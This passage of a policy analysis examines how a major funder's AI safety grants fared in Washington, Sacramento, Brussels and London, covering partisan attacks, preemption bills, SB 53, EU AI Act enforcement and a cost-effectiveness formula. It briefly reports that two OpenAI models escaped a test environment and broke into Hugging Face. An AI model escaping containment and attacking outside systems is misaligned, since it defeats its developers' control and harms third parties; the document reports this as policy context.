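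The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in the middle of the month. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, called its ideology "dangerous". On September 17, the day Crozier's article on the funders of AI warnings appeared, Gold (2026) described the effort behind the posts in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the president's allies were presenting Dario Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism".

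The stated objection was that the movement spread panic and obstructed the military. Nolan and Forlini suspect that another purpose was to discredit public worry about AI before it led to legislation. Altman and Amodei had both given loud warnings the week before, and Trump had rejected an international slowdown. Effective altruists were also an easy target because about 70% of them placed themselves on the left in a 2024 survey, and they were mostly young, white, male and highly educated.

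The attacks did not obviously work on the public. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and hostility to AI seems to have grown after the campaign began. But grantees in Washington depend less on the public than on a few hundred officials and aides, many of whom work for the president or his party. An aide to a Republican senator now had a reason to avoid being seen with a group funded by effective altruists. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Amodei denied any link to the movement by November, although he was a key figure in its early days.

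The administration's remarks were aimed at the movement and Anthropic, and did not name Coefficient Giving. Cruz had singled out RAND in his 2024 letter, but he was in the minority then. From January 2025 he chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, so one of the grantees' sharpest critics controlled hearings on NIST and many AI bills.

### A conservative grantee leaves

Open Philanthropy had foreseen the danger of partisanship. Berger and Oehlsen made it a principle to keep AI safety bipartisan, because American lawmaking seldom works without votes from both parties. Some of their other positions should have appealed to Republicans. They were sceptical of much regulation aimed at smaller harms, and they wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. They also saw value in the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, the bipartisan bill to create the regulatory office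 Mitt Romney had proposed.

One grant seems to be evidence against this. Open Philanthropy gave $423,500 to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank, for research and advocacy meant to improve AI safety. It called this an "exit grant", a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other donors. Open Philanthropy had previously supported FAI in June 2023. Its description of the exit grant doesn't include a date or reason for the exit.

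It is hard to judge how damaging the decision to stop funding FAI was without knowing when it was made. Stopping shortly before the 2024 election would have been bad timing, since FAI's contacts became far more useful once Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Stopping in mid-2025 would look more deliberate. The motive is even less certain. The staff may have thought the work weak, the donors may have disliked some of FAI's other positions, or FAI may have had better offers. Observers who infer that the funder abandoned conservatives are relying on a single grant.

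Some evidence suggests that the funding was not tied to one party. Horizon's fellows worked for both parties. Caleb Watney, whom Coefficient Giving put in charge of its US AI policy work in 2026, had worked at the free-market R Street Institute and Mercatus Center as well as the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute.

Still, those examples do not replace what FAI offered. A conservative think tank can argue for AI safety in its own name to people who would ignore the same argument from a university, while a fellow in a Republican office follows the senator's instructions. None of the four main recipients of federal policy money after 2022 is a conservative organisation. The exit grant was about 0.7% of the $62.4 million they received, so money was almost certainly not the obstacle. Coefficient Giving could show how seriously it took its principle by publishing the share of its policy grants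 that went to right-leaning groups each year.

### Rival money from industry

In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen noted a "new and well-financed opposition" to many AI safety efforts. Its most visible part was Leading the Future, a political committee that launched that August with more than $100 million pledged by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee's main target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and it planned to spend many millions of dollars on advertisements against his run for Congress, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (2025).

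The pledges alone exceeded all the traceable federal policy awards of the previous three years, and the money could be spent on election campaigns, which Good Ventures is not allowed to fund. The foundation can pay RAND to explain why a threshold should be 10²⁶ operations, but a legislator who fears an expensive primary may vote against the threshold without disputing the explanation. Companies and individual donors such as Moskovitz could respond by funding campaigns themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI rules. The donation helped the campaign for regulation, but it also gave opponents more reason to associate that campaign with Anthropic.

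OpenAI began to fund think tanks too, on a much smaller scale. In August 2026 it divided $1 million among 14 projects, with up to $1 million more in credits for using its models (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). That averages about $71,000 in cash per project, well below a usual first grant under Coefficient Giving's 2024 call for proposals. The projects concern jobs, benefits and society's resilience to AI. OpenAI did fund institutions on both sides, including joint work by the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute, a pairing that a funder with a bipartisan aim might have wanted.

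### The fight over state laws

Preemption, or whether Congress should override state AI laws, became the central question of federal AI policy in 2025. If it does, the federal law sets the rule for the whole country, which makes influence over its text very valuable.

That summer Republicans put a long moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out. The opposition was less uniform than the vote suggests. Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Many opponents were defending states' rights, or laws that protect children and consumers, rather than rules on catastrophic risk. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected to the moratorium. Funded groups may have helped supply arguments, but the coalition was so broad that they are very unlikely to have decided the result.

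In December 2025 the White House tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called the failed attempt the White House's second major defeat on the subject in Congress that year.

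Trump then turned to the powers he had without Congress, and Congress began to write narrower bills:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 creates a task force to sue states over AI laws |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 4, 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, publish a draft that would bar some state laws for three years |
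| July 1, 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposes a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators draft a bill with preemption and a power to block unsafe models |
| November 19, 2026 | Trahan calls for a version that spares stricter state laws |

The December order had the same weakness as Biden's, because a president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal state laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center made that argument the week Trump signed it (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But the order could still threaten states. It made those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money and assigned lawyers to challenge them. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from the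 Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The threat had less effect elsewhere, and states were passing more AI rules six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

By the end of November 2026 no preemption statute had passed. The leading bill was the FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte and Trahan. Their June draft would have made large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks while stopping states from regulating the development of models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill itself would stop states from placing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident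 reports.

Trahan's change would turn this ceiling into a floor. If federal law required developers to report a serious incident within 15 days and a state required it within three, the state's deadline would still apply under a floor but not under a ceiling. Real laws are harder to compare. If a state requires yearly audits but no incident reports, and federal law requires incident reports but no audits, somebody has to decide which law protects people more. Who decides may matter as much as the text.

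The bill covers subjects close to those that people in the funder's network had proposed in 2023. Alstott's idea of holding back unsafe models, which Biden's order had left out, returned in the September Senate draft, along with a duty of care for developers (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Kingdon's theory would predict this of ideas that specialists keep promoting between policy windows. But the similarity is weak evidence of influence, because no public account traces either bill to a grantee's draft, and by 2026 reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control had given legislators their own reasons to act.

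According to Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, the midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Cruz will lose his committee chair. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so a federal law still needs either his agreement or many Republican votes, and his officials have spent months telling Republicans that AI safety is a Democratic cause.

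### The FTC, a proposed ban and talks with China

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. It wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could change how it designs its models. The FTC needed no new statute because it could already investigate unfair and deceptive practices. Grantees have no documented role in the inquiry. The traceable grants went mainly to specialists in technology and national security, who were not well placed to influence a consumer protection agency.

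Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar later prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Open Philanthropy's clearest connection to the bill is a distant one through the Center for AI Safety, which it had funded and whose 2023 statement helped make extinction a subject for Congress. The bill's sponsors are all from the left, and a total ban fits poorly with the proportionate rules that Berger and Oehlsen said they wanted.

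Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, after their governments had agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. Trump said that both leaders wanted some "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) pointed out that no written statement contained that promise. Only a national government could hold such talks, which supports Open Philanthropy's choice of Washington even if the talks have produced little so far.

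Two grantees, the Safe AI Forum and RAND, work on closely related subjects, but neither has a documented role in the talks. The missing record is weaker evidence that they played no part than it would be in Congress, where drafts and testimony are public, because unofficial advisers to two rival governments have good reason to keep their work private.

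## Would the money have had more influence in Sacramento, Brussels or London?

The money would probably have had more influence outside Washington, if influence means binding rules for frontier developers. California and the European Union imposed such rules while Congress passed none. One modestly funded grantee also had visible connections to the results in Brussels and London. But only Washington controls American chip exports, and a federal law could still override California's.

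| Measure | Developers it reaches | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Those spending over $100 million to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Safety tests, yearly outside audits, ability to shut a model down | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeats | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
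| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU; extra duties for the most capable | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
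| UK AI Security Institute | Those that agree to testing | None | None | Operating since November 2023 |

### California's two attempts

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the stricter of the California bills. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, submit to annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Dean Ball, a policy analyst who doubted the bill, agreed on Lawfare's podcast that it was "an effort to legislate on behalf of all Americans". Few companies train frontier models, most of them work or sell in California, and they were unlikely to build a separate model for one state.

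Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The new law kept the idea that developers should publish their safety plans, which Ball had praised in a Lawfare discussion of the veto. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that governments know too little about frontier AI to write detailed rules, but that waiting for better evidence could be dangerous. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose enough for the state to check them.

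The law works in four steps:

1. A large developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as the bill, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, requires.
2. The developer has to follow its own framework. If it doesn't, or if it makes false statements, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis.
3. It reports critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
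4. Employees who report dangers get legal protection, and the state's Attorney General enforces the penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

The second step is weaker than it looks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could comply by announcing that it does almost nothing about these risks. It could also drop a promise by publishing a new framework.

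Industry lobbying weakened California's AI safety bill before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). A California State Assembly analysis shows that amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Wiener called that a mistake. The likely reason is the harm requirement in the law's narrower definition of an incident, since the hack is not known to have injured anyone.

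Newsom then asked experts how to strengthen the law. Their proposals would let the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing from training to deployment, order emergency shutdowns, and cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). One of the experts, Rob Reich, had been a senior adviser to the federal AI Safety Institute.

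None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to speed it up.

On most AI rules, other states followed California more quickly than other countries followed Washington. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden companies to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53.

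Ideas also moved between Sacramento and Washington. Alstott gave the Senate a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Biden put it into his order, and SB 53 uses it too, so it survived in state law after Trump revoked the order. Work that Open Philanthropy funded in Washington may deserve some of the credit. In the other direction, the FRONTIER Act in Congress covers much the same subjects as SB 53.

The funder's network also worked on the California bills directly. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that helps to develop and promote it. Berger and Oehlsen listed SB 53 among the proposals they found valuable, and wrote that the funder had supported "some but not all" of the work on their list. Two GovAI researchers co-wrote the Carnegie report, which advises California on carrying out the law. Two of their co-writers have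 since joined Coefficient Giving.

These connections don't show that SB 53 needed the funder's help. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, more support than the bill needed to pass. More money might have mattered most in the fight over amendments, where a few extra advocates could have defended the $10 million penalty or the reporting of near misses. But Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, and he may have signed this one only because it was weaker.

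### Brussels

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to carry that risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A code of practice turns these duties into specific measures. Commitment 8, for example, requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who provides assurance that the controls work. The company must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Signing the code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

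Markus Anderljung of the grantee GovAI was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code's rules on systemic risk, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). His role is unusually easy to document because he held a public post, whereas RAND's help with Biden's order became known mainly through the press. Other GovAI staff advised the Commission on which models and companies the Act should cover.

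This influence was also cheap. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025 on all its work in Britain, Europe and the United States. Open Philanthropy's traceable awards to GovAI in 2024 and 2025 totaled at most $4.0 million, compared with $62.4 million for US federal policy from 2023 to 2025. Still, GovAI had other donors, and the EU would have produced a code without Anderljung. His post shows that a grantee had access, but not which passages would have been different without him.

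The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, lists its new powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to correct a problem and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is

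0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million,

or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a spokesman told OpenAI and other developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). California's experts were still only recommending similar powers in November. However, a European recall would remove a model only from the European market.

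The EU has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. A funder could have helped by training technical specialists for European agencies, as Horizon does for American ones.

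American pressure could also weaken enforcement. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American technology companies. The Commission might therefore hesitate to fine OpenAI or Google even if the law didn't change. The EU has already postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. But its powers over general-purpose models, which matter most here, took effect on schedule, and the Commission sent its first requests within a month, so there is little sign so far that pressure has stopped their enforcement.

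### London

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Developers give it access because they want its expertise, or because refusing would look bad.

The institute has nonetheless outlasted Biden's reporting requirement. A Conservative government founded it, a Labour government kept it after the 2024 election, and it was still testing American models in 2026. For this kind of work, support from both main parties may protect access better than a legal requirement that one president can revoke.

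The funder's network had close links to the institute. Jade Leung, who is the institute's chief technology officer and advises the prime minister on AI, had earlier helped to lead GovAI. GovAI alumni have taken jobs at the institute, and GovAI has lent staff to the institute's parent department, much as American nonprofits lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Berger wrote that engineers at Arcadia Impact, a grantee, were designing tests for the institute. He also wrote that the technical safety team had spent about $25 million on better benchmarks for AI agents, and that the British and American governments were using some of them.

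The totals for policy work exclude grants for benchmarks, although benchmarks help governments decide whether a model is dangerous. A funder paying for a benchmark also doesn't have to choose between capitals, because more than one government can use the same test.

It is much less clear that more money in London would have produced binding rules. GovAI moved its main office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI that year, but its plans for 2026 gave more weight to the United States. They included a larger presence in Washington, more research for American policymakers and a course for congressional staff. GovAI's leaders may have thought the best opportunities were there, or may have been following their donors' interests.

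### A formula for comparing two capitals

A simple formula helps to separate the reasons for choosing one government over another. The influence that a funder gets from $1 million is roughly

*I* = *s* × *p* × *d*,

where *s* is the share of frontier development that a rule would reach, *p* is how much the money raises the chance of getting the rule, and *d* is the chance that the rule lasts. Here are invented numbers for the same safety rule in Congress and in California's legislature:

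| Input (invented) | Washington | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frontier development reached (*s*) | 80% | 70% |
| Rise in the chance of a rule per $1 million (*p*) | 0.2 points | 1 point |
| Chance that the rule lasts (*d*) | 90% | 50% |
| Influence per $1 million (*I*) | 0.144 points | 0.35 points |

Sacramento and Washington have similar reach, since both can regulate most American developers and neither can regulate Chinese ones. Sacramento has a much higher *p* because one party controls the legislature and few people work on the subject there. Its *d* is lower because Congress might override the state law. On these numbers, a dollar has about 2.4 times as much influence in Sacramento as in Washington.

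Any one of these changes would put Washington ahead, if the other inputs stayed the same:

- California's rule has less than a 21% chance of lasting.
- $1 million raises the chance of a federal rule by more than 0.49 points.
- $1 million raises the chance of a California rule by less than 0.41 points.
- California's rule reaches less than 29% of frontier development.

Even if a federal rule covered every frontier developer in the world, Washington's score would rise only to 0.18, which would not be enough. Muehlhauser's stated reason for starting with the United States was that the leading companies were there. That argument about reach is a good reason to prefer America to Europe, but it gives little reason to prefer Washington to Sacramento.

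The second condition looks hard to meet. At 0.49 percentage points per $1 million, the $62.4 million of traceable federal awards would have raised the chance of a federal rule by about 30 points. The bills of 2023 and 2024 failed largely because a few senators opposed them, and grants to think tanks seem unlikely to have raised the odds that much.

California's SB 53 is less certain to survive. Congress twice refused to preempt state AI laws in 2025, but the FRONTIER Act could still do so. However, a federal law that replaced SB 53 might keep some of its rules.

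The value of *p* also falls as money arrives. Moses cites an estimate that only 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year. If returns are logarithmic, as Open Philanthropy usually assumes, Sacramento's advantage would disappear once spending there reached

$3 million × 2.4 ≈ $7.3 million a year,

which is only $4.3 million more than the assumed total. Even a funder who accepted every number in the table would therefore have no reason to move most of its budget. It would keep a large programme in Washington and spend perhaps a fifth of what the traceable federal awards came to in 2025 on California.

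The table also compares only laws, not executive orders, which are easier to get than federal statutes but also easier to revoke. If $1 million raised the chance of an order by one percentage point and the order had a 20% chance of lasting, Washington's score would be 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.16 points, barely higher than its score for a statute.

### Where Washington has no substitute

The formula assumes that the two governments could pass equally valuable rules. If a federal rule would do more than 2.4 times as much good as California's, Washington is the better choice on the same numbers. The case for Washington is even stronger for policies that only the federal government can adopt. California, for example, has almost no power over chip exports.

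Muehlhauser's list included policies to track chips and keep them from hostile governments, as well as policies to get developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents. A funder who cared most about the chip policies had good reason to concentrate on Washington, whatever happened in California. That reason was much weaker if the funder mainly wanted the policies on developers.

State laws can also make work in Washington more valuable. With SB 53 already in force, the question is whether Congress will let it continue. Suppose that $1 million spent on the preemption debate raises the law's chance of lasting from 50% to 51%. Because the law reaches 70% of frontier development in the example, that is worth

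0.7 × 1 point = 0.7 points,

or twice as much as spending the money on a new California bill. The reverse is true as well, because a working state law gives federal negotiators something to copy or preserve. Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will supply evidence for federal policy.

Funding AI policy work in the US therefore did not require a focus on Washington. US-focused groups could work on state bills, and some did. Berger and Oehlsen listed SB 53 under national policy work, beside the bill for a new federal regulator. Tax law gave no reason to prefer Congress, since the same federal limits apply to lobbying state legislatures. But RAND, CNAS and Horizon were built to serve federal officials, and the team's dedicated post for US advocacy was in Washington. An organisation set up to brief the Pentagon cannot easily switch to tracking legislators' votes on a California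 bill when the governor threatens a veto.
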